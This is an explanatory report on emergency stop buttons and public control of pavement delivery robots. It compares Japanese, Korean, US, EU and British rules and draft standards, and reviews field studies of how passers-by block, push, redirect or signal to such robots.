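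### Who moves the robot, and who resets it?

Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop must not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing it. An emergency stop can hardly meet the second requirement when the robot is on a crossing. In Tallinn, for example, stopping in the traffic lane would only have kept the robot in the path of a bus.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is preparing a standard for this type of machine, which would take precedence over ISO's general one. The draft, *E-transporters* (2025), has separate provisions for emergency and protective stops and a table of braking distances. It also lists an "emergency evacuation mode", presumably for getting a robot out of a dangerous place. According to the association, the final vote was close.

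Until a robot can move out of the way by itself after a stop, people have to move it. The brake that prevents it from rolling down a ramp also makes it hard to push out of a road. Freeing the wheels automatically, as the XPRIZE robot's wireless stop did, would be fine on a level competition floor but dangerous on a hill. A separate brake release that works only while someone holds it would be suitable in both places. This release matters most for heavy robots such as the Hakobo, which weighs about 100 kg. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), people with mobility disabilities wanted bystanders to have instructions for disabling a broken robot and moving it safely out of the way.

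ISO requires a person to reset the stop at the button itself, so a remote operator can't do it. Releasing the button must allow a restart but not trigger one. The machine's instructions must also tell people to find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it. A bystander can release it but knows little about the robot's condition. The operator has that data, so the sensible arrangement is for someone at the scene to release the button once the robot is out of danger, and for the operator to check the cameras and give the command to start.

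Factories sometimes padlock a pressed stop button so that nobody can release it too early. On a street, a padlock would leave the robot stuck until someone arrived with the key. After an injury, though, the robot should stay off until staff or police have seen it. The Japanese association's guidelines require companies to be able to send someone to the scene, and to follow the instructions of a police officer who has used the emergency stop.

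A restarted robot may also have the wrong position. *ロボットの自律走行時における停止ボタンの動作認識* (Morimoto, 2024) describes an outdoor robot whose stop button cut power to the motor driver without signalling the navigation software. The software kept calculating as if the robot were moving, so its estimate of the robot's position became increasingly wrong. Morimoto made the control program send a message when someone pressed the button, so that the navigation program waited until the button was released and then headed for the next point on its route. In January 2024, the robot completed its competition course in practice, a first for the laboratory. Skipping a point is riskier on a delivery, where the skipped point might be the safe place to cross a road, so the operator should check the route as well as the cameras before restarting.

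## Which delivery robots must have a stop button that the public can reach?

Japan requires an emergency stop button on every delivery robot that uses the pavement under its ordinary rules. The button must be easy to operate from the front and the rear, so passers-by can reach it, but the police describe it as a tool for their own officers. American states generally require brakes and a label with the owner's details instead. European law requires emergency stops on most machinery but does not specify whether passers-by should be able to use them.

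### Japan's law

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022, with effect from 1 April 2023. Companies previously tested their robots under road-use permits. They can now run a robot after giving at least a week's notice to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The economy ministry and the research agency NEDO reproduce the rules in a handbook for companies, *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024).

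To qualify as a "remotely operated small vehicle" under the Act, a robot must have an emergency stop device. It must also have an electric motor, be controllable from a distance and have no sharp projections that could hurt pedestrians. It must not be able to exceed 6 km/h, and it can be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting its sensors.

Because the button is part of this definition, leaving it off changes how the law classifies the robot. Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) explain in a notice to their officers that a remotely controllable vehicle that fails these conditions counts as a car or a moped, depending on the power of its motor. It then loses the right to travel as pedestrians do, which a pavement robot needs.

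The regulation under the Act sets three criteria for the device:

- It must have a push button that people can easily operate from both the front and the rear of the robot.
- The button must differ enough from its surroundings in lightness, hue or saturation for people to identify it easily.
- Pressing it must stop the motor immediately.

These criteria leave much of the design to the manufacturer. The regulation does not require a red button, a particular height, a label or a latch. A green button on a white robot could meet the colour rule, although few passers-by would take it for an emergency stop. The regulation also requires only that the motor stop, so a robot on a slope could keep rolling.

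Shimane Prefectural Police say that if a robot runs at night, its button must be easy to identify in the dark. Officers there can also order an operator to remove anything that blocks access to the button. The National Public Safety Commission can approve a manufacturer's model after checking the button against the three criteria, but manufacturers don't have to seek this approval.

### Is the button meant for passers-by?

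The police in Kagoshima and Shimane give the same two reasons for requiring a stop button. First, a police officer must be able to stop the robot if it loses its connection and nobody can control it remotely. Second, people who use one of these vehicles without remote control, for example by riding on it, need a way to stop it if the remote function switches on by accident. Neither police force mentions passers-by.

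The Act itself allows police officers and traffic wardens, in urgent cases, to stop or move a robot that is causing serious danger or is likely to obstruct traffic. In cases like those in Pittsburgh and Miami, someone needed the power to move the robot.

Nothing in the Act or the regulation tells ordinary people that they may or should press the button. Nothing in the rules for the button reserves it for the police either. Someone who sees a robot rolling towards a toddler can reach the button and press it, but has to decide alone whether that is allowed. (Liability for stopping a robot without good reason is a separate question.)

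This is odd, because a robot on a shopping street is almost always closer to a shopper than to a police officer. An officer who has never seen a particular model needs much the same button as a shopper, one that is easy to find and to reach from either end of the robot. The physical control is already there, so a short printed instruction would probably be enough to let the public use it.

A Japanese robot must display a standard sign and the number that the commission issued when the company gave notice, but the Act does not require it to display a telephone number. In Shimane, a police officer can speak to the operator through the robot's audio equipment, if it has any. To telephone the operator instead, the officer first asks the prefecture's traffic planning division for the telephone number in the company's notification. A passer-by who can't get that telephone number would have to call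 the police and read out the number displayed on the robot, unless the company has chosen to print its contact details there.

### What must the company tell the police?

A company must report the position and shape of the robot's emergency stop button before it starts operating. It must also report the route, the robot's size and top speed, where the remote operators work, and how to contact them. If any of these details change, the company must give notice again.

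Shimane's police also use the notification to ask how the robot alerts its remote operator when someone presses the stop button, what the robot does when the connection is slow or fails, and how many robots one person can operate. The traffic planning division then passes the information to the police station that covers the route. If it reaches the officers on patrol, they should know where the button is before they meet the robot.

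The police can also act against the company afterwards. For example, if a robot gets stuck on a railway crossing and endangers people, the commission can order the company to fix the cause and keep its robots off the road until it has.

### What does the industry's standard add?

The Robot Delivery Association's safety standard repeats the legal criteria for the button and adds the alert to the remote operator. It also covers sending video and sound to the operator, signals that show people nearby what the robot is doing, emergency warnings to them, and voice calls. With a voice link, a passer-by could explain why they pressed the button, without having to look for a telephone number.

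According to the handbook, the standard also requires brakes that reliably stop the robot. This requirement deals with the weakness in the legal wording about the motor.

Like the Act, the association's operating guideline focuses on officers. Its published outline covers cases where a police officer or traffic warden, whose instructions the company must follow, presses the stop button. It has no equivalent rule for anyone else, so an operator who gets an alert and sees a worried pedestrian on the camera has to rely on the company's own procedures.

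The association's review covers the robot, the remote-control equipment and how the two work together. A company that pairs a certified robot with different control equipment needs another review. This makes sense for a stop button, which has to work with both the operator's alarm and the motor.

The standard may not be compulsory. According to the handbook, companies currently need to pass the association's review, but Shimane's police say that a company may support its notification with other objective documents, such as the manufacturer's specifications. The button is therefore a firm legal requirement, while the voice call depends on an industry standard that a company might be able to avoid. In practice, companies seem to go through the review. Four had certificates by February 2025, and nine by May 2026.

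The association also plans to collect accident reports, possibly within 24 hours of each accident. Its secretary-general told a May 2026 meeting of Japan's public-private council on delivery robots that the association also wants information on near misses. If companies include every press of a stop button, with who pressed it and why, these reports could show how often passers-by use the buttons. Nobody appears to publish such figures yet.

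### Why do faster robots need a different arrangement?

Japan's definition excludes robots that can exceed 6 km/h, and a stop button on the body may not be enough for these faster models. Panasonic told the council about a trial robot that kept to a low speed on pavements and reached 9 km/h on the road. It had the usual emergency stop button, but the company also gave its safety staff wireless buttons that did the same thing.

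In Panasonic's slower trials, a member of staff could walk behind the robot and deal with any trouble. Staff could not keep up with the faster robot, which travelled at 9 km/h, so the company posted people along the route who could see it and stop it from a distance. They never had to press a button, so the trial does not show whether the buttons would have prevented an accident, but it does show that Panasonic thought they were necessary. An untrained pedestrian is unlikely to catch a robot that trained staff could not keep up with.

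Rakuten, an online retailer, tested a small Avride pavement robot with safety staff in Tokyo in March 2026, at up to 8 km/h. The law treated the robot as a car at that speed. Rakuten had to show that the robot's brakes were good enough, but the robot didn't fit into an ordinary brake tester, so the company compared the robot's measured stopping distance with a calculated one.

A wireless stop button works well for staff because the company knows who has it, but the company cannot give one to every passerby. An app that let anyone stop any robot would lead to pranks.

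### South Korea

South Korea used to rely on people who accompanied the robots. Ryu, Baeck and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Study on the Development of Safety Requirements Using a Risk Assessment* that traffic law then treated delivery robots as vehicles and so barred them from pavements and crossings, while motor vehicle law did not recognise them as cars. Two trials went ahead under a "regulatory sandbox", which exempted the companies from some rules on condition that they designate a route with enough room, put a trained driver in the field, report accidents and buy liability insurance.

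A stop button for the public mattered less when a trained person walked beside the robot. The country has since moved towards robots that travel alone. Since November 2023, outdoor robots have been allowed on pavements if they pass a safety certification. Robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h are eligible. It is unclear whether the certification requires a stop button that the public can reach.

The Korean researchers' risk assessment also gives a good reason for a stop button on robots that are standing still. They identified 26 hazards and rated 16 of them medium or higher. One hazard they rated high was that a robot could suddenly start moving while a pedestrian is trying to help it past an obstacle, and hit or trap the person.

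Someone helping a stuck robot needs to be sure that it will stay stopped. Pressing an emergency stop before lifting the robot off a kerb would ensure this, if the button latches and the brake can be released. Ryu and colleagues proposed ten groups of product requirements, including one on restarting and another on how the robot moves after an error, but none of the group headings mentions an emergency stop for the public.

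### The United States

The United States has no national rule for pavement delivery robots, so states and cities set their own. Ryu and colleagues' summary of state laws as of 2021 does not list a stop button among the requirements. The laws required a label with the owner's details, brakes, lights, reflectors and insurance, and limited the robots' speed and weight.

A delivery robot's brakes let its software or remote operator stop it, but a pedestrian can't operate them. A rule that requires brakes therefore doesn't, by itself, require a stop control that the public can reach.

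The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and provincial officials, gave similar advice in a 2021 white paper. Japan's economy ministry summarises the paper in *より配送能力の高い自動配送ロボットの社会実装に向けて* (2025), a collection of background material on foreign robots and rules. The association recommended brakes that can bring a robot to a controlled stop, and advised states to ban people from intentionally interfering with or obstructing robots. The paper isn't binding, but a state that adopted this ban without an exception for emergencies would discourage people who might prevent an accident.

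Speed limits also affect whether a stop button would be useful. According to the ministry's material, Texas allows these robots to travel at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) on pavements. A city may set a lower limit, but not one below 7 miles per hour (11.2 km/h, or 3.1 metres per second). The runner in the earlier calculation, who moves at 3 metres per second, could not catch up with a robot travelling at even that speed.

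Los Angeles limits the robots to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) on pavements, so more people there could reach a stop button. The city's rules, as the ministry summarises them, cover speed, weight and where a robot may travel, but don't include a public stop button.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has a general requirement that could apply to delivery robots. Its 2023 Machinery Regulation requires machinery to have one or more emergency stop devices, with controls that are clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible. In January 2027, the regulation is due to replace an older directive that contains much the same requirement.

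As an exception, a manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not let people take the special measures the danger requires. A robot company could argue that its sensors will already have stopped the robot by the time anyone reaches a button. That argument is reasonable when the sensors work but much weaker when they have failed to detect someone.

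The Regulation also does not specify who needs quick access to the stop button, or explicitly require that the public be able to reach it. On a factory machine, the person who needs access is usually the worker who operates it. But a delivery robot's operator may be in another city, and the people it could injure are members of the public, who could not use a button under a locked lid.

Where relevant, the Regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. This may lead companies to treat remote control as the main safeguard and give less thought to the person standing beside the robot.

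Britain still has machinery rules based on the European directive, with a similar requirement and exception. Unlike Japan, it does not appear to require robots to have a stop button within the public's reach before they can use the pavement. British delivery robots usually travel at up to 4 miles per hour (6.4 km/h), according to *Delivery Robots*, a page by the walking charity Living Streets. That is close to Japan's limit, so a button like Japan's would be about as easy to reach on a British pavement.

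### International standards

Two international standards could eventually make the rules more alike. One is ISO 4448, which Bern Grush, who leads the work on it, describes in a World Economic Forum article as a draft standard for mobile robots in public areas. Grush argues that the robots cannot rely on the behavioural cues that people give each other and need practical standards for signals. A draft cannot oblige any company to fit a stop button, and even a finished standard is voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires it.

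The other is the IEC's draft for delivery robots, 63281-2-2. Japan proposed it, and a working group has been developing it since November 2022. It became a committee draft for vote in January 2025, and the Robot Delivery Association then expected publication that year. In May 2026, the association was still waiting for the final vote.

The IEC draft covers emergency stops, so it is likely to affect robot hardware more than ISO 4448 does. A robot could still meet an emergency-stop requirement with a button that only trained staff know how to find. To protect bystanders, the standard or the law that adopts it would have to require a button that the public can reach, as Japan's regulation does.

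| Law or standard | Is a stop button within the public's reach required? |
| --- | --- |
| Japan, Road Traffic Act | Yes, but no text tells the public to use it |
| South Korea, outdoor robot certification | Unclear |
| US state laws | Generally no; brakes, owner's details and number instead |
| Los Angeles | No such rule in the ministry's summary |
| EU machinery law | Emergency stop required, with exceptions; public access not specified |
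| British machinery law | As in the EU |
| ISO 4448 | No binding requirement; still a draft |
| IEC 63281-2-2 | Draft covers emergency stops; voluntary unless a law adopts it |

### What do the robots on the street carry?

Japan's delivery robots show that a public stop button is practical even on a small one. The handbook's pictures of the main robots that run under the Act include models from Panasonic and from Mitsubishi Electric, which supplies a robot by the American company Cartken. According to the ministry's material, Cartken's Model C is 60 cm tall and weighs 45 kg, about the size of a Starship robot. It can reach 9.7 km/h, well over the Japanese limit, so Cartken and Mitsubishi Electric must adapt its speed for Japan, which is a bigger change than adding a button.

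In February 2026, Rakuten had ten robots delivering from 26 shops and restaurants to 188 places in and around the Harumi district of Tokyo. It told the council that it uses Avride's model for this service. When these robots run as remotely operated small vehicles, Japan requires them to have a stop button that people can reach from both ends. That requirement doesn't apply to Avride's robots at Ohio State University. They may have the button anyway, since building one version is often cheaper than building two, but students there can't assume that they do.

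Starship, Serve and Coco do not appear to advertise an emergency stop for passers-by on their American robots. They offer other ways to reach a person, including the label that state law often requires. A QR code on the label could open a reporting page with the robot's number already filled in, which would make it easier to report a robot that is blocking a ramp.

Starship's robots have microphones and speakers, so a remote operator can talk to people nearby, but only while connected and listening. If the operator is watching another robot, a passer-by who shouts may get no answer and has no way of knowing whether anyone heard.

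Serve's first model, which the delivery company Postmates unveiled in 2018 before Serve became a separate business, had a "Help" button, a touchscreen and a video chat display that customers and passers-by could use. People use a help button to ask someone at the company to act, so the button doesn't stop the robot by itself. It is unclear whether Serve's current robots still have these features. The ministry's material describes a Serve robot with cameras, satellite tracking and an alarm system to deter theft and vandalism. If someone grabs a robot to keep it out of the road, the system may treat this as theft, and a loud alarm could make them let go.

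Coco had one remote operator for each robot when the ministry's researchers looked at the company in October 2024, so an operator was well placed to respond if bystanders could get the operator's attention. People connected with the company told the researchers that the robot's top speed of about 19 km/h can be dangerous on a crowded pavement. The robot was running at about 8 km/h in Texas and California.

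DoorDash's Dot is the hardest of these robots for a pedestrian to stop. It travels on roads and cycle lanes as well as pavements, and can reach 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). A button on its body would be useful only once it had slowed down or stopped.

| Robot | Stop button for the public | Other ways to reach a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panasonic and Cartken models in Japan | Required by law | Voice calls, under the industry standard |
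| Avride in Tokyo | Required by law when limited to 6 km/h | Voice calls, under the industry standard |
| Avride in the US | Not generally required | Label where state law requires it |
| Starship in the US | Not generally required; none advertised | Label, microphone and speaker |
| Serve | Not generally required; none advertised | Label; the 2018 model had a help button and video chat |
| Coco | Not generally required; none advertised | Label |
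| DoorDash Dot | Unclear | Depends partly on how the state classifies it |

### Do emergency services get instructions?

Police and fire crews may need to do more than press a button, so they have to know how to reach the operator, whether the robot could start again, and how to move it without damaging the battery or hurting themselves. California requires companies that run driverless cars on its roads to give emergency services a plan with this kind of information. Lawmakers have had less reason to demand the same for pavement robots, which are lighter and slower. But an officer who finds one at a crash scene has similar questions.

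Japan's notification system partly meets this need, because the police receive the button's position and the operator's contact details in advance. It helps less when an ambulance or fire crew arrives first, because the law requires operators to notify the public safety commission. A company could inform those crews by giving every emergency service on the route the same page of instructions and printing the essential steps on the robot.

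## Can people stop or turn a robot without a button?

Anyone can usually stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it, which triggers a protective stop. Turning one is harder because companies don't appear to offer passers-by any way to direct it by pointing or speaking. Someone who wants the robot to go elsewhere has to push it round or persuade a remote operator to steer it.

### How does a person's body stop a robot?

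Many of the laws that allow delivery robots on pavements require them to give way to pedestrians. To comply, a robot typically detects an object with its sensors, estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds, and brakes if the two would come too close. It then waits, since most pedestrians soon walk on. If the object stays where it is, the robot looks for a way round, and if there isn't one, it keeps waiting or alerts a remote operator.

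None of these steps depends on why the person is there, so someone tying a shoelace and someone guarding an open cellar get the same result. This helps strangers, who don't have to find a button or wonder who is allowed to press it.

A robot blocked by a person looks for a way round, so someone standing still can hold it only where the pavement is too narrow for it to pass. If a person about 50 cm wide stands in the middle of a 2-metre pavement, they leave 75 cm on each side. A Starship robot is 57 cm wide, so it would have only 9 cm to spare on its left and right. The software probably requires more clearance than that near a person, so the robot would wait. On a 3-metre pavement there would be 1.25 metres on each side, and the robot could drive past after a delay unless the person kept stepping sideways to stay in front of it.

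People also have to step out far enough ahead of the robot, at least a metre if it is travelling at 6 km/h and more than 7 metres if it is travelling at 18 km/h.

### When does standing in the way fail?

Pedestrians normally give way by letting the robot pass, but this fails if it then reverses. The employee who was hurt at Arizona State University had waited for the robot to pass before she walked on, but it then changed direction, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee* (2024).

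It also fails if the sensors miss the person. A standing adult is about the easiest obstacle for them to detect. Someone crouching or sitting on the kerb is a smaller and less typical target, and some sensors may miss an outstretched leg or a crutch. The glass shelter in Chicago shows that several sensor systems can miss the same solid object. A bystander who thinks a robot has failed to detect someone would do better to stand upright, well ahead of it, with room to jump aside.

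Even when people manage to stop a robot, it may then block their way. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), a study of TikTok videos, describes a robot that met an elderly woman on a mobility scooter. She had to stop and find a way round it, and a man stepped off the pavement to get past.

People also can't tell how long a robot will stay stopped. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, analysed six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. These robots are bigger than most delivery robots and do a different job, but they also have to get past pedestrians. In one clip, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and a mother with a child, and all four people stopped too. After a few seconds they began to walk round it, but the robot then set off towards the mother, who had to pull the child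 along almost at a run to get by.

A stopped robot looks the same whether it is giving way or stuck, so the people around it don't know whether to go first. Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", a name from earlier research on self-driving cars. Someone who has just blocked a robot has the same difficulty when they want to step aside.

In another clip, a robot was cleaning the floor by an empty gate when passengers began to leave a plane. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley as the crowd moved around it, and a cleaning supervisor took manual control and drove it away. Roboticists say that a robot "freezes" when it stops because it can't find a path that keeps enough distance from everyone. A delivery robot that freezes in a crowd outside a stadium normally has no supervisor beside it, and the people around it can't drive it.

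### What do people in the street actually do?

People mostly get out of the robots' way. Pelikan and colleagues filmed the English robots on three days between August 2022 and March 2023, and one of the researchers spent another week observing robots in Tallinn. They didn't count encounters, but they describe many ways pedestrians adjust to the robots, often so slightly that nobody remarks on it. One pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamp post, twisted sideways and lifted a bag to keep clear of both.

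The researchers conclude that people in the street "grant passage" to the robots, and that the deliveries depend on this work. They add that accommodating a robot doesn't mean accepting it. The walk-along study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* similarly concluded that people on crowded streets continually showed the robots a courtesy that the robots did not return. Pedestrians in that study seemed to care more about keeping their distance from each other than from the robot.

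*Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* examined a week of video from ten places on Northern Arizona University's campus. It judged how serious each conflict was by its post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. It found that people had to change course to avoid collisions. Post-encroachment time is good for finding near misses, but it can't show whether someone who ended up close to a robot was trying to stop it.

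In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) recorded 25 encounters with delivery robots in West Hollywood and looked at whether pedestrians veered, stopped or changed speed. The sample can illustrate these reactions but is too small for a reliable estimate of how common each one is.

Students in San José watched Kiwibots for 12 hours in autumn 2021, nine of them downtown and three in a shopping mall. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the robots often stopped and started, seemingly at random, and that people walked round them or changed direction much more often than the robots moved round people. The most common reaction was taking pictures, followed by getting in the robot's way. Some people blocked it by accident while looking at it. Others deliberately stepped in front of it out of curiosity, a few of them repeatedly. There were some close calls, but the robots hit nobody.

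The TikTok study gives the clearest count of deliberate stops. Its researchers searched the site in November 2022 and kept 117 of 612 videos. In these videos, 20 people changed their path to make way for a robot, 8 stopped for one, and 6 deliberately stepped in front of one to test it. One of the six pretended to tie their shoelaces, apparently to hide the test from the robot. At least four of the six were filming or aware of the camera, so some may have been performing.

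These numbers don't show what share of passers-by would block a robot, because people post videos of unusual events and the researchers searched for delivery robots together with the words "lost" and "why". But they do show that deliberate blocking usually isn't an attempt to prevent an accident, since none of the six people who did it was trying to prevent one.

In one video, a person shouted "stop!" in terror at an approaching robot. The researchers present this as a case of a robot giving no sign that it was going to stop, so it may well have stopped because of its sensors rather than the shout.

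Most of the robots in these studies gave way to people. Vroon and colleagues, whose experiment the TikTok study summarises, instead tried to provoke conflicts by driving a remote-controlled robot that ignored people. This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which hidden researchers control a robot that participants take to be autonomous. People tended to avoid the robot or pause to look at it. If people move aside even for a robot that won't give way, they are unlikely to block one that just looks a little odd.

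| Study | Site and amount | Making way | Deliberate stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pelikan and colleagues | Two English towns, about 12 hours | Frequent, not counted | No adult described stopping a robot to prevent harm |
| Northern Arizona University | Ten campus sites, one week | People changed course | Study measured near misses, not motives |
| Marohn | West Hollywood, 25 encounters | Veering, stopping, changes of speed | Not the subject of the study |
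| Alexander | San José and a nearby mall, 12 hours | Frequent | Some, out of curiosity |
| TikTok study | 117 videos | 20 changed path, 8 stopped | 6, to test the robot |
| Brown and colleagues | Airport, 6 hours of cleaning robots | Passengers walked round or hurried past | Staff took manual control |

The table contains no clear case of a passer-by stopping a moving robot to protect somebody. The researchers saw hardly any emergencies, so this is weak evidence about how people act in them, but it is stronger evidence about habit. People get a lot of practice at stepping aside for robots and almost none at stopping them, and many will probably step aside in an emergency too.

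### How have passers-by turned robots?

The best-known example is Tweenbots, an art and design project by Kacie Kinzer, a student at New York University. Around 2009, she built small cardboard robots that could only roll straight ahead at a constant speed, and released them in the city. Each had a smiling face and a flag with its destination and a written request to point it in the right direction. According to Kinzer, one robot crossed Washington Square Park from the north-east corner to the south-west in 42 minutes, with help from 29 people.

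Many people freed a Tweenbot that was stuck against a bench or a kerb, but one man redirected a Tweenbot that was still moving, even though the request written on its flag was for something else. He saw that it was heading for the road, judged that this was dangerous and turned it back the way it had come, telling it that it couldn't go that way.

A Tweenbot was easy to correct because it was small enough to turn with one hand and obviously harmless, and its flag showed that anyone could touch it. It also had no route of its own, whereas if a passer-by turns a delivery robot away from a road, its software will detect that it is facing the wrong way and plan a route back to the same crossing.

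The Autonomous City Explorer, a much larger robot from the Technical University of Munich, could follow directions from pedestrians (Bauer and colleagues, *The Autonomous City Explorer*, 2009). It travelled about 1.5 km from the university to Marienplatz, the city's central square, without a map or satellite positioning. It approached people to ask the way, and when someone pointed, it estimated the direction from their posture. People could also mark the goal on a picture on its touchscreen. The robot interacted with 38 passers-by before it reached the square.

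The experiment showed that untrained people can steer a robot by pointing, but the setup made this easy. The robot stood still, faced one person and asked a question, so it could treat the next gesture as an answer. People could also show what they meant on the touchscreen. A bystander who points at the road and waves at a moving delivery robot has none of these advantages.

Liang and colleagues had a robot ask people for directions in a public place. According to their abstract in RO-MAN's *Technical Program for Wednesday August 27, 2025* (2025), the answers mixed geometry with topology. A geometric answer might be "twenty metres that way", and a topological one might be "past the café and through the doors", which a robot can follow only if it recognises the café. Some people refused to help, so a robot can't count on the first person it asks.

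### Do robots understand gestures and words from strangers?

People do try to direct delivery robots. In the TikTok videos, 11 people spoke or gestured to a robot that wasn't moving or had gone somewhere it shouldn't. One tried to direct a robot out of a marching band. Another beckoned and said "come on" to a robot that hadn't moved when the light turned green.

People can't easily tell whether beckoning to a robot works. A waiting robot will usually set off eventually, and if it does so just after someone beckons, the gesture seems to have worked. People made this kind of mistake about stops too. One person who was filming a robot when it halted said, "It sees me, so it stopped", but the researchers thought this was wrong. Three drivers backed up or drove away because they believed a robot had detected their car and was waiting for them. Someone with a false idea of what robots respond to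 may rely on it in an emergency.

The bystanders at the police tape in Los Angeles succeeded only because a remote operator was watching and interpreted what they did. So a wave or shout may be worth trying on any robot with a camera or microphone.

Lotz, Schomakers and Ziefle (2024), in *User Requirement Analysis for Voice and Gesture Interactions With Delivery Robots*, had people try voice or gesture commands on delivery vehicles that follow a person, each 1 by 2.2 metres. They interviewed 24 people in Germany in December 2021, 15 about gestures and 9 about speech. Participants had to get two vehicles carrying furniture to follow them, unload both, and then switch to controlling only one. The gesture group memorised a set of standard commands beforehand, while the speech group used their own words.

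Both groups worried that the vehicles would misinterpret them. One woman thought that if she called one vehicle, both might come. Another worried that people nearby would think she was beckoning to them. A man compared the system unfavourably with a remote control, where he knew for certain what each button did.

These participants were prospective users, mostly young women, who had time to practise in a laboratory with no traffic around them. A passer-by in the street would have a harder time because they wouldn't have learned the gestures. They might also face several robots from different companies, and if each company chose its own signals, a raised palm might stop only some of them.

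Speech recognition accuracy varies greatly with the speaker. Pinto-Bernal and Belpaeme tested a talking robot with elderly people in care homes. In their abstract in the programme of RO-MAN (2025), a conference on human-robot interaction, they report 95% accuracy for standard French but only 45–56% for Dutch dialects such as West Flemish. A language model restored the sense of the conversation after about half of the errors.

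A robot that listens only for "stop" in a few languages should do better than one that has to follow a conversation. But streets are noisier than care homes, and a bystander has little time to repeat the word. A second shout may also fail because the speaker's accent hasn't changed. An alternative recogniser in the care-home study handled dialects better but was slow, which is a serious drawback for a stop command.

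A robot that stops whenever anyone shouts "stop" will also stop when a parent shouts it at a child. This delays the robot by a few seconds on a pavement but could leave it in front of a car on a crossing, so the software would have to take the location into account.

### Can someone just push it?

Touch doesn't depend on the robot recognizing a signal. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a pedestrian who grabbed a robot's antenna and pulled it while walking past, so people can get hold of a moving robot. But an antenna is a poor handle, and the pull looked more like aggression than an attempt to correct the robot.

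Wheels roll forwards easily but resist sideways movement. If the friction coefficient between tyre and pavement is 0.6, a plausible value for rubber on a dry surface, dragging a 35 kg Starship robot sideways takes about 200 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 20 kg weight. Pushing one end takes less force, because the robot pivots about the other, and most adults could turn it this way. Dragging a 100 kg Hakobo sideways would take almost 600 newtons, which is too much for most people alone.

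The motors may also resist a person's push. Unless the software is designed to recognize the push as a command, it will try to steer the robot back on course, as it would after a bump. A robot designed for bystanders could use its wheel and motion sensors to detect a firm sideways push, then cut the drive and roll freely for a few seconds. It would need to distinguish a push from a kick or an attempted theft, and to keep its brake on when on a slope.

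### Whose commands should a robot obey?

The people Lotz and colleagues interviewed wanted a vehicle to obey only its user. One was afraid that a stranger would stop her robot for fun and that it would then obey the stranger instead of her. Participants suggested that users should have to identify themselves before giving commands. This makes sense for someone in charge of a load of furniture, but it would prevent a passer-by from ordering the vehicle to stop if it rolled towards a toddler.

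The two interests are easier to reconcile if stopping and steering have different rules. Anyone should be able to stop a robot on a pavement, because a mistaken stop there usually does little harm. A command to move or change route is riskier, as the episode at the police tape showed, so the robot should accept it only from its operator or someone the operator has approved. A robot could still let anybody push it a metre or so out of the way, which would have been enough for Ackerman in Pittsburgh. Crossings and railway lines need an exception, because stopping a robot there may put it and others in more danger than letting it continue.

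Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Participatory Design for Delivery Robots to Prevent and Address Impediment*, asked ordinary people to help design how a robot should respond when somebody won't move. In focus groups, 13 participants came up with seven types of people who might impede a robot, on purpose or by accident, and developed five "robot personas", or styles of response. In an online survey, another 49 people rated how well the responses suited the different types. According to the abstract in the RO-MAN programme, they clearly preferred passive and polite responses to assertive ones. Whether the robot had a male or a female voice made no significant difference.

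A survey can measure which response people find acceptable, but not which one gets the robot moving again. The preference does suit safety, though, because a robot that edges forward or orders people aside would weaken the one stop control every pedestrian has, which is standing in its way. Even a polite "excuse me" might persuade someone to step away when they had good reason to stand there, such as a child sitting on the ground behind them. The robot can't detect that reason, so after asking once it should keep waiting and alert its operator, who can look at the video and ask the person what is wrong.

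## Which lights, sounds and movements tell people that a robot needs correcting?

Speech is the clearest way for a robot to tell strangers what it needs, but some people find it rude. Lights and beeps attract attention but leave people unsure what to do. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a stationary robot needed help. Researchers do not seem to have tested any signal that a moving robot could use to ask passers-by to stop it.

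To correct a robot, a bystander has to notice it, understand its state, know what to do, and see whether the action worked. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) describes roughly the first three steps, calling them perception, comprehension and the selection of an action. One of the researchers worked at Starship. The last step matters because someone who can't tell whether a push or a button press worked may repeat it or give up too early.

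A company trying to find out why people ignore a signal can check whether they notice it, then whether they understand it. If they walk past without looking, the signal needs to be brighter or louder. If they look puzzled, words may work better than a beep. If they understand and still do nothing, the compliance–reactance framework suggests the cause may be reactance, or resistance to being told what to do. A clearer signal probably won't help then, but a friendlier one, or one that gives a reason, might.

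The table rates six kinds of signal for an ordinary street. The ratings are judgements based on the experiments below and on how each signal works.

| Signal | Noticing it | Understanding the robot's state | Knowing what to do | Seeing that the act worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Good if it flashes, worse in sunshine | Only if people know the code | Poor | Good if it changes at once |
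| Tone | Good, even from behind | Poor | Poor | Good if it differs from the request |
| Speech | Good, except in noise or with headphones | Good | Good, in a language the listener knows | Good |
| Text | Poor | Good close up | Good close up | Fair |
| Displayed face | Only from the front | Shows that something is wrong | Poor | Only from the front |
| Movement | Good | Ambiguous | Can show a direction | Good if the robot drives on |

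### What if the robot hasn't detected the problem?

A robot can signal for help only after its software has detected a problem, such as being stuck or losing its connection. These signals are no use when the software has misread the street. The Serve robot that broke the bus shelter in Chicago had not detected the glass, so a light meaning "driving normally" would have stayed on until the crash. Such a light might even reassure people who would otherwise be suspicious.

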